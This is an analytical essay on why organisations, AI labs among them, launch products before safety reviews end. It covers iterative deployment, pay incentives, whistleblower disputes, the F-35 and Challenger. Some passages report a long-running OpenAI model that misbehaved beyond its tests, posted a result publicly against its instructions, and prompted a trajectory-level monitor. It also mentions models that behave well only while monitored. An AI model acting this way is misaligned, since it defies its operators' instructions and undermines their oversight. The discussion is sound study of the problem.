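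Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) challenges the idea that armies naturally prefer to attack. Before 1914, French officers believed that short-service conscripts could hold a prepared line but not attack, so they campaigned for longer service and an offensive doctrine. In 1928 parliament cut service to one year, largely because the left feared that a professional army could threaten the republic. Officers held the same belief about conscripts, but now adopted a defensive doctrine. Kier concludes that domestic politics set the limits within which the army worked, and that the army's culture determined what its officers thought possible within them. Interest alone therefore does not predict which doctrine a unit will adopt.

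Posen also found that civilians who felt threatened could overrule a service's preference. In the late 1930s British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force, which favoured bombers, to put more money into fighters for home defence. So a doctrine that suits a unit is most likely to prevail when leaders see little danger in leaving the unit alone. This agrees with Krasner's view that units make policy where presidents are not paying attention.

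### Iterative deployment as a company's doctrine

Iterative deployment, or release in steps, becomes a doctrine when a company teaches it to staff and uses it to justify a steady series of launches. It offers the benefits that Posen identified in military doctrine. Staff can replace the open question of whether a model is safe with a routine of releasing, monitoring and repairing. Each launch brings in customers as well as information, so the product team can present its budget as spending on safety. If the best evidence comes from use, the company that runs the system holds most of that evidence, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge its judgement. These benefits give product staff a motive to believe in the practice, but they do not show whether it works.

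OpenAI makes a serious argument that deploying a model reveals problems that testing misses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. Staff paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When they replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never fully match real use.

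The case for early deployment also includes its benefits to people outside the company. In a 2025 statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. Under that view, developers could only rehearse for that moment and treat weaker systems with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it sees learning from the current system as the best way to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. If a company withheld three models in a row and released the fourth, the public would face all the accumulated change at once, with no practice on the weaker versions.

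This is a good argument for small steps, but it doesn't justify taking them quickly. If a company launches a new model every month and outsiders need six months to study each, the public gets gradual change without the time to adapt to it. The argument also doesn't justify skipping a review. OpenAI's 2026 article calls testing before deployment essential and says that subsequent use should be limited and monitored, with staff able to intervene, pause or roll back.

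The doctrine is more likely to encourage premature deployment by changing how people regard unfinished work. If staff expect to find the remaining faults after release, an incomplete test seems less serious, and a reviewer who wants three more weeks of testing has to explain why releasing the system would not answer the question sooner. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the 2025 statement, arguing that it subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The statement gives GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first withheld, as an example of caution disproportionate to a system's power. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that year, from the smallest version to the largest, which is a form of iterative deployment.

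### When learning from failure works

A company can learn safely from failures if they are small, if someone notices them and if staff can undo the damage.

Failures may not stay small as models improve. Suppose a company's first release has a 20% chance of a serious failure costing $1 million, an expected loss of $200,000. Its staff learn from every release and halve the chance of failure each time. If a more capable model triples the cost of a failure at each step, the expected loss rises to $300,000 on the second release and $450,000 on the third. If the cost grows by only 50% at each step, the expected loss falls to $150,000 and then to $112,500. The practice makes successive releases safer only if learning reduces the chance of failure faster than new capability raises its cost. A company's past record can show how quickly it has been learning, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a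 kind of failure that has not happened yet.

Staff also have to see the failure. A chatbot that insults its users will soon appear in the news, but a model that gives slightly wrong medical advice, or behaves well only while monitored, may do harm for a long time before anyone traces the harm to it.

Whether OpenAI can reverse a deployment depends on what has left its control. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or a dangerous method that a user has learned. In a harmless example from the company's 2026 article, the long-running model posted a result on a public website against its instructions. Staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the technique into their own work.

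Limited internal use of a closely watched model can meet all these conditions, whereas general release of a model that could help someone attack a power grid meets few of them. Delay also carries risks, since people may need capable models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in a September 2026 statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Pachocki added that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness.

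### David Robinson's objection

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had just resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. This work put him in a good position to see how reviews and launch dates fitted together.

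Robinson regards iterative deployment as another name for trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hard-working, but adding that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and that the work now required "something much closer to perfection the first time".

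He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, the company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. This reply answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not Robinson's main point, because a company that pauses after a failure is still learning by trial and error.

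Robinson is right that a method of learning from failures needs some failures, but the word "guarantees" makes this point seem stronger than it is, because a longer review would also miss some faults. Much of the safety of aviation, one of his models, comes from investigating crashes. However, regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and engineers understand aircraft well enough to say in advance what the tests must cover. By calling for new science, Robinson concedes that nobody yet understands AI models that well. Until someone does, a company cannot simply copy the nuclear industry's procedures, and must choose between learning from limited use and not building the more capable system.

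His essay only partly supports the explanation based on units. He blames a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise. If safety staff, product staff and executives all shared that confidence, no unit had to persuade a reluctant leader, and the haste came from an assumption common to the whole company. The published extracts do not describe a launch that a product team pushed through against reviewers' advice.

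### Does the doctrine serve an interest, or is it true?

A doctrine that favours early deployment can serve a company's interests and still be right, just as a surgeon earns money from an operation that the patient may need. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages before it sold access to any model, so the practice did not begin as a justification for product revenue. By 2025 the company had a large business and was describing its early caution about GPT-2 as disproportionate. One would expect that change if commercial interest had shaped the doctrine, but OpenAI could also have changed its mind because GPT-2 turned out to do little harm.

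A more direct check is to compare the size of a release with what the company says it wants to learn. Suppose a fault appears at random in one session out of 10,000. About 30,000 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 1,000 testers could produce those in a month by using the model once a day. Releasing the model to 100 million people would do almost nothing more to help find that fault. A general release would help find a fault that appears once in 10 million sessions, which takes about 30 million sessions to detect with the same confidence. But this is a sensible way to find such faults only if the harm from one occurring would be acceptable. When a company goes from a few testers to everyone without saying what the larger group would reveal, learning is probably not its main reason for the release.

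It also matters whether any result could count against the doctrine. OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode does support the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. But if the company treats a trouble-free release as evidence that the approach is safe, and a troubled one as evidence that it is informative, it can never discover that the approach was wrong. German planners similarly protected their doctrine when they changed the war game instead of the plan.

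A company can avoid this by writing down before a release which questions the release should answer, how many users that requires and what result would make it withdraw the model. An outsider could then compare the document with what the company did. If staff stopped adding users at the stated limit, even with customers waiting, the doctrine was guiding their decisions. If they reached the limit and then raised it, the outsider should ask which unit proposed the change and what it stood to gain.

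## How do careers and pay reward launching over objecting?

The way a company pays and promotes the members of a unit largely determines what they gain from an early launch. The company can record a launch's date and often its revenue, but nobody can observe an accident that a delay prevented. Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of the work it needs.

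### Rewarding only the work that shows

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides her effort between two tasks. Her employer can measure the first task only roughly and the second not at all, so it can pay a bonus only for the first. If both tasks take time from the same working week, a larger bonus for the first leads her to neglect the second.

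The employer should therefore pay a smaller bonus than the measured work alone would justify. In simplified notation, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

b = (V1 − k × V2) / (1 + R)

Here V1 is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, and V2 is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. The number k is how many hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. R is zero if she doesn't mind risk, and rises with her dislike of risk and with how much luck affects the measure.

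Suppose an extra hour spent on a launch is worth $300 to a company, an extra hour of safety review is worth $500, and R is zero. If staff drop half an hour of review for each hour they add to the launch, the best bonus is $50 per added launch hour. If they drop 36 minutes, the best bonus is zero. A company that ignored the effect on review would pay $300 an hour and get too little review.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an essential task is unmeasured, a flat salary can be the best contract even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus, out of interest or pride. The assumption is reasonable for safety work, which many engineers do because they care about it. A strong reward for launching draws them away from that work.

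Another option in the model is to give the two tasks to different people, as a company does when it sets up a separate safety team on fixed salaries. That works well if each group can do its job alone. Safety reviewers usually can't, because they need engineers' time and a manager's agreement to wait, and the company may still reward the engineers and the manager for launching.

### An example with invented figures

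In a hypothetical case, launching a product before its review ends is worth $20 million to a firm and $100,000 to the leader of the product team. Skipping the rest of the review adds a 5% chance of a failure that would cost the firm $1 billion and the leader $500,000 in lost pay and prospects. The firm's expected loss from failure is $50 million, so it expects to lose $30 million by launching early. The leader's expected loss is $25,000, so she expects to gain $75,000.

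The firm should wait if skipping the review adds more than 2% to the chance of failure, but the leader does better by launching unless it adds more than 20%. If early tests suggest that the added risk is between 1% and 10%, more testing is worth paying for from the firm's point of view because it could change the firm's decision. The leader would prefer to launch at any figure in that range, so for her more testing is only a delay.

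The leader's expected loss shrinks further if the firm might not trace the failure to her, if she may have changed jobs by then, and if the harm takes years to appear. The table adds these conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Leader's expected loss | Leader's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| The firm has a 40% chance of tracing the failure to her | $10,000 | $90,000 |
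| She has a 50% chance of having left beyond the firm's reach | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| The failure comes three years later, and she discounts the future by 20% a year | about $2,900 | about $97,100 |

If all three conditions hold, even a certain failure would cost her only about $58,000 in expectation, so she would still gain overall. Delay helps the firm much less, since it still expects to lose about $18 million if it discounts the future by 10% a year.

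Shares in the firm can bring a leader's interests closer to the firm's. In the original example, a leader who owned 0.25% of the firm would bear $75,000 of its expected loss, which would cancel her gain. But if she can sell her shares after a successful launch and before the failure, they give her another reason to hurry. Shares also do not make her bear harm to outsiders that the firm never pays for.

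Sometimes the firm itself gains from the gamble. A start-up worth $300 million cannot lose $1 billion, so its owners' expected loss is at most $15 million and an early launch leaves them $5 million better off. The leader and the owners then both want to launch early, and no unit has to persuade anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes both problems in companies that build frontier models, arguing that their managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that owners and managers of start-ups likely feel pressure to survive as well as to win the market. These claims are inferred from incentives and need support from evidence about how people in such companies behave.

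### What technology workers report

The most direct evidence about promotion comes from product managers, who coordinate the people working on a product. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles, mainly in the United States, Britain and Canada. One interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff", and that he could not get promoted while he was unable to ship his product. He also complained that companies stop launches without telling staff how to proceed, which he called a disaster for the company. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, but 77% said that nobody had made clear what responsible use meant. Some product managers who seem to prefer launching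 may therefore be unsure what else to do.

Smith and colleagues also found that respondents who reported clear incentives for responsible work were more likely to report audits and bias tests, which take time and other people's help. They were not significantly more likely to report privacy precautions, which a manager can take alone. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, but the same people reported both the incentives and the practices, and conscientious managers may both notice more incentives and run more tests.

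These managers thought they were applying standards set by senior leaders, not deciding whether a product was safe to ship. But ethics staff described product managers as holding the power, because they controlled a project's time and money, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were often friendly but told ethics staff there was no time before the launch. They also tended to consult ethics staff only after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any serious recommendation would cause a delay. The interviewees said leaders set these launch dates to beat investors' expectations.

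Ethics staff struggled to show results that their companies valued. One interviewee had interned at a company that made money from user engagement. His team was supposed to prove that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing its use, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder, and the intern had three managers in three months. Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals carried the risk of objecting. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection and too little seniority.

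The problem predates the current AI boom. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them worked on responsible AI as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance assessments, and interviewees most commonly said their employers judged them on work that produced revenue. In several organisations, leaders created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models about to be deployed. Some volunteers had risked their careers to do this work, which benefited the company.

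For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns of any kind and interviewed 21 of them. When one engineer warned that a feature would wrongly deny people insurance, his manager threatened to dismiss him if he did not build it. A director told another engineer that his career in the aid sector was practically over. Debt and dependants made it harder to object, as did work visas, because an immigrant who loses a job may soon have to leave the country.

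Two of the engineers did get their way. One refused to take part in a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or dismiss him, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. The other found an error in a simulation of construction cranes. Several widely reported crane accidents had recently made the possible harm visible, so his company welcomed the warning and investigated at once, and he suffered no harm for reporting the error.

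All these studies depend on what people chose to say. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers who already had ethical concerns, and they warn that their sample cannot show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organisational obstacles, which invites people to describe them. In a broader survey, more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This gives some reason to think unease is widespread, but developers can regret a project without thinking it launched too early.

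*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that appeared up to August 2025. It found that staff had become more aware of responsible AI and that work on it had become more professional and routine, but that many staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, and controlled experiments in only two. There is good evidence that staff believe their companies reward launches more than caution, but little evidence about how much sooner products launch as a result.

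### Promotion at Google

Google is the best-known example of a company where engineers say launches earn promotion. Michael Lynch, a software engineer, described its promotion process in his 2018 essay *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*. Candidates wrote up their achievements for a committee of senior colleagues who did not know them. Lynch had spent much of his time repairing and documenting an old system, and the committee turned him down because he could not show how this work had affected the company. He then began choosing tasks by how they would look to the committee. Other former employees have blamed the same incentive for Google's habit of launching products and later abandoning them.

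The committees had the sensible purpose of stopping managers from promoting their favourites. But people who do not know a candidate have to rely on evidence a stranger can understand, such as a launch or a metric that rose. The fairer procedure may therefore have made unmeasured work less useful for getting promoted.

It is less clear that these promotions led anyone to skip a safety review. An engineer who needs a launch to get promoted has a motive to get past the reviewers, but she still needs a way to do it. Praveen Seshadri, whose company Google bought in 2020, complained of the opposite problem after he left. His essay *The Maze Is in the Mouse* (2023) describes an organisation that put avoiding risk before everything else. Both accounts can be true if staff want launches for their careers and any reviewer can delay one. Google replaced its performance-review system in 2022, so Lynch's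 account may not describe its current practice.

### Growth and integrity at Facebook

Facebook had separate units for increasing use of its products and for "integrity work", its term for limiting harm from them. Much of what outsiders know about the units' disagreements comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the civic integrity team, gave to The Wall Street Journal and the US authorities in 2021.

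In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", which gave weight to comments and shares. Its researchers found that the score also favoured angry and divisive posts. Integrity staff proposed removing the part that predicted how far a post would spread through repeated sharing. Facebook did so in 2020 for posts about politics and health. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She reported to colleagues that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not approve it if it materially reduced interactions.

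The integrity team was in the same position as the intern in the study by Ali and colleagues. The drawback of its proposal appeared within days in a figure that the whole company watched, while the benefit was spread across millions of users and hard to count. Facebook had tried to correct this imbalance in early 2019 by telling staff that it would consider progress on social problems when calculating their bonuses. The multitask model suggests that this helps only if the company can measure such progress nearly as well as it measures use.

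In December 2020, shortly after the American election, Facebook broke up the civic integrity team and moved its members into other parts of the company. Facebook said it wanted to spread their work more widely. Haugen saw this as a sign that the company was no longer willing to invest in preventing harm.

The documents are better evidence than interviews because staff wrote them at the time for one another, but they only partly support the explanation based on units. The units disagreed as one would expect, but Stepanov's report shows Zuckerberg setting the condition himself and gives no sign that growth staff had to persuade him. The dispute was also about a change to a product already in use, so it isn't an example of a launch before a review had ended.

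### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

Staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay as equity. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign and said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could sell their equity only when it allowed them to, and former staff also worried that the company would exclude them from sales.

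Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. They still had to protect confidential information.

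These terms applied when people left, but they could also discourage current staff from objecting, because an employee who thinks a serious dispute might end in her departure has to consider what she would lose. Nobody has shown that the terms changed a particular launch decision. Such an effect would be hard to detect because it would consist of objections people never made.

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in the same month. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. Leike's complaint is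 evidence that research on future risks competed with current products for resources, but he did not describe a launch that went ahead without its review. He joined Anthropic later that month, so leaving did not end his career.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers disagree, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

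The investigation reportedly began after a September article about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model said to use a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder to follow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The three deny being the source of the leak. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling.

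Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. All three had also argued inside the company against new designs that would make models harder to monitor but more capable, which could benefit the company commercially. None of the reports describes them trying to stop a particular launch.

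OpenAI's stated reason is plausible in one respect. Anthropic has given METR staff much the same access as its own employees, but Hindustan Times reports that the company forbids employees to discuss model designs with them because of the risk of leaks. Two competing companies thus treat the same information as especially secret. Open criticism was also common. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Wang as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. If OpenAI had wanted to punish public dissent as such, it could have dismissed many others. About three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

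However, OpenAI has not published the details an outsider would need to check its account. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company found a "pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To check whether OpenAI did this, an investigator would need to know how it treated product staff who shared similar information.

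The effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what they believe it was. Wang said she feared that staff would now be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was happening. If employees can't tell which conversation led to their colleagues losing their jobs, they are safest saying less to everyone outside the company. OpenAI could reduce this effect without admitting fault by stating precisely what staff may discuss with auditors.

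Earlier dismissals led to similar disputes. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics work, while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. The article also reports that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved individual staff into product teams. Such moves may involve ethics staff in projects earlier, but they also give managers who need the launch control over the staff's assessments.

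### Safety staff have careers too

Safety staff also respond to pay and blame, which can make them too cautious. In the invented example, suppose a reviewer gains nothing from an early launch and would lose $200,000 if a product she cleared went wrong. Suppose also that finishing the review would reduce the chance of failure by only 0.1 percentage points. Launching early would then be worth $19 million to the firm, but she would still prefer to wait because she loses nothing by waiting. A leader who hears from her and from the head of the product team receives two slanted opinions and cannot assume that the truth lies halfway between them.

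A public resignation can also bring rewards. A well-known safety researcher may receive attention, speaking invitations and offers from rival companies, which makes leaving much easier for him than for an engineer on a work visa. These rewards don't make his criticism wrong. David Robinson's essay about leaving OpenAI, for example, should be judged on its account of how the company works, whatever he gained or lost by publishing it.

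People who leave are also a poor sample of those who worked there. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, and 20 of them think it ignores their reviews. If ten of those 20 leave, along with five of the other 180, two-thirds of the leavers will report a problem that only a tenth of the staff saw. A journalist who interviewed all 15 would have a vivid but misleading account of how common the complaint was.

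The sample can also mislead in the other direction. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the most damaging knowledge may have the strongest reasons to stay silent. While OpenAI's old exit terms were in force, former employees risked more by criticising the company than by praising it.

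Documents are less vulnerable to this problem, because their contents do not depend on who later decided to speak. OpenAI's exit papers are particularly good evidence that objecting could be expensive, since the company acknowledged the terms and withdrew them. Promotion records would show more directly whether launching helps a manager's career. A company could compare two-year promotion rates for managers who postponed a launch at a reviewer's request and managers of the same rank who launched on time. It would have to account for the possibility that weaker managers run into more problems in review. No leading AI developer appears to have published such figures.

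## How do engineering commitments make a launch hard to stop?

A manager whose own career would not suffer from a delay may still find a launch hard to stop, because her organisation has already spent the money, ordered the parts and promised a date. In a safety review, the people who want to launch normally have to show that the system is safe. Late in a large project, the people who want to wait often have to show that it is unsafe, which is difficult while tests are unfinished. Three mechanisms can shift the burden of proof in this way: people defend decisions they have already made (escalation of commitment), production starts before testing ends (concurrency), and faults that have done no harm come to seem normal (normalisation of deviance).

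### Escalation of commitment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a company's financial head. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, and the others were told that a previous executive had chosen. All then read that the chosen division had either prospered or declined, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it decline gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

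Giving more money to a declining division can be reasonable, since the division may need it. But the students who had inherited the failed choice saw the same figures and gave less than those who had made it. The usual explanation, as Whyte (1993) describes it, is self-justification, in which people try to make their earlier decision succeed to prove that they are competent.

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists one attempt that failed and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect. The effect probably occurs in some settings, but it is too unreliable to assume in any particular project.

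Where escalation of commitment occurs, an objector has to persuade the person who approved a project's earlier stages that she may have been wrong. Incomplete evidence lets her keep her original view, while a newcomer can treat the same evidence as a reason to wait. One remedy is therefore to have somebody else judge the project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, found conditional support for this in a working organisation.

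### Concurrency and the F-35

Armed forces sometimes buy a weapon in quantity while its makers are still developing and testing it. This can get the weapon to troops years earlier, but if the tests go badly, the buyer already owns many faulty copies and stopping the factory is expensive.

Suppose a factory builds ten aircraft a month and loses $100 million for each month it stands idle. A test lasting three more months may reveal a fault that would cost $5 million to repair in each finished aircraft. Waiting for the result would cost $300 million, while repairing the aircraft built in the meantime would cost at most $150 million. Building is therefore cheaper than waiting, even if engineers are certain that the test will find the fault. An engineer who wants to stop the line has to show that the fault is dangerous, because an unresolved question is no longer reason enough. A manager who refuses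 to stop may not be committing the sunk cost fallacy, since the cost of stopping is still to come.

The F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the American armed services and their allies, is the largest example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has followed it since 2001. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), production started in 2006, but the original development programme ended only in March 2024, more than a decade late. GAO found that the heavy overlap between development and production and a lack of adequate knowledge were major causes of the rising costs and delays. The estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in 2023, partly because the Pentagon added upgrades.

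The same pattern occurred again with Technology Refresh 3, a package of new computers and software for the F-35. Lockheed put the hardware into new aircraft before the software was ready. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, then resumed in July 2024 with what Defense One (2025) calls a "truncated" version of the package. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Officials told GAO they expected combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade in 2026, three years behind schedule.

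GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which the American fleet's aircraft could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal year 2021 to 25% in 2025. Air Force officials said the latest fall was partly because the programme had accepted new aircraft that could not perform missions due to the software delays. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion. The F-35 programme office told GAO that it and the services had put buying aircraft ahead of building the capacity to repair them.

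The services had ageing aircraft to replace, and in July 2015 the Marine Corps became the first to declare an F-35 squadron ready for combat. That month the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, wrote that the Marines' trial at sea had not been a proper operational test and could not show that the F-35 was fit for combat. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, had publicly called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice", but the Pentagon slowed its orders rather than stopping them.

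This is strong evidence that concurrency is hard to reverse, because even leaders who understood and disliked it found reversing it too costly. It is weaker evidence of premature deployment. American law permits only low-rate production of such a weapon until operational testing ends, and the Pentagon kept the F-35 in low-rate production until March 2024. But Lockheed had delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets by then, which defeated much of the law's purpose even though the Pentagon had followed its wording.

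### How damage to Challenger's seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either ring. The Rogers Commission found that the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, had learned over several years that some hot gas did reach them.

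| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol kept the design, although Marshall engineers called it unacceptable |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not report the damage at the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA waived its requirement for a backup in March 1983 |
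| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Accepted further damage up to a predicted limit |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot had passed two primary rings between segments | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had damaged the secondary ring | Marshall imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row |

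In 1984, ring damage that had been a warning became acceptable up to a set limit. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had sealed in a laboratory test. Managers treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin. Damage that should never have occurred was now expected, so further damage within the predicted range seemed to confirm the analysis. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum, but Marshall blamed an inadequate leak test on that joint and continued to rely on similar calculations for the joints between segments.

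The leak test contributed to the problem by blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas through. When Marshall doubled the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. When it doubled the pressure again, the share reached 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure that the rings were in place.

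Successful flights also seemed to show that the danger was small. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. A rocket with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight has a 29% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the shuttle's 24 earlier successes were compatible with a very high risk. In his appendix to the report, Feynman wrote that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

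Some engineers did not accept the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but the shuttle kept flying while the team worked, and its members complained that other departments were obstructing them.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and laboratory tests had shown that a cold rubber O-ring was slow to spring back into shape. At 100°F the O-ring kept contact with a moving metal surface. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the O-rings had to seal within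 a fraction of a second.

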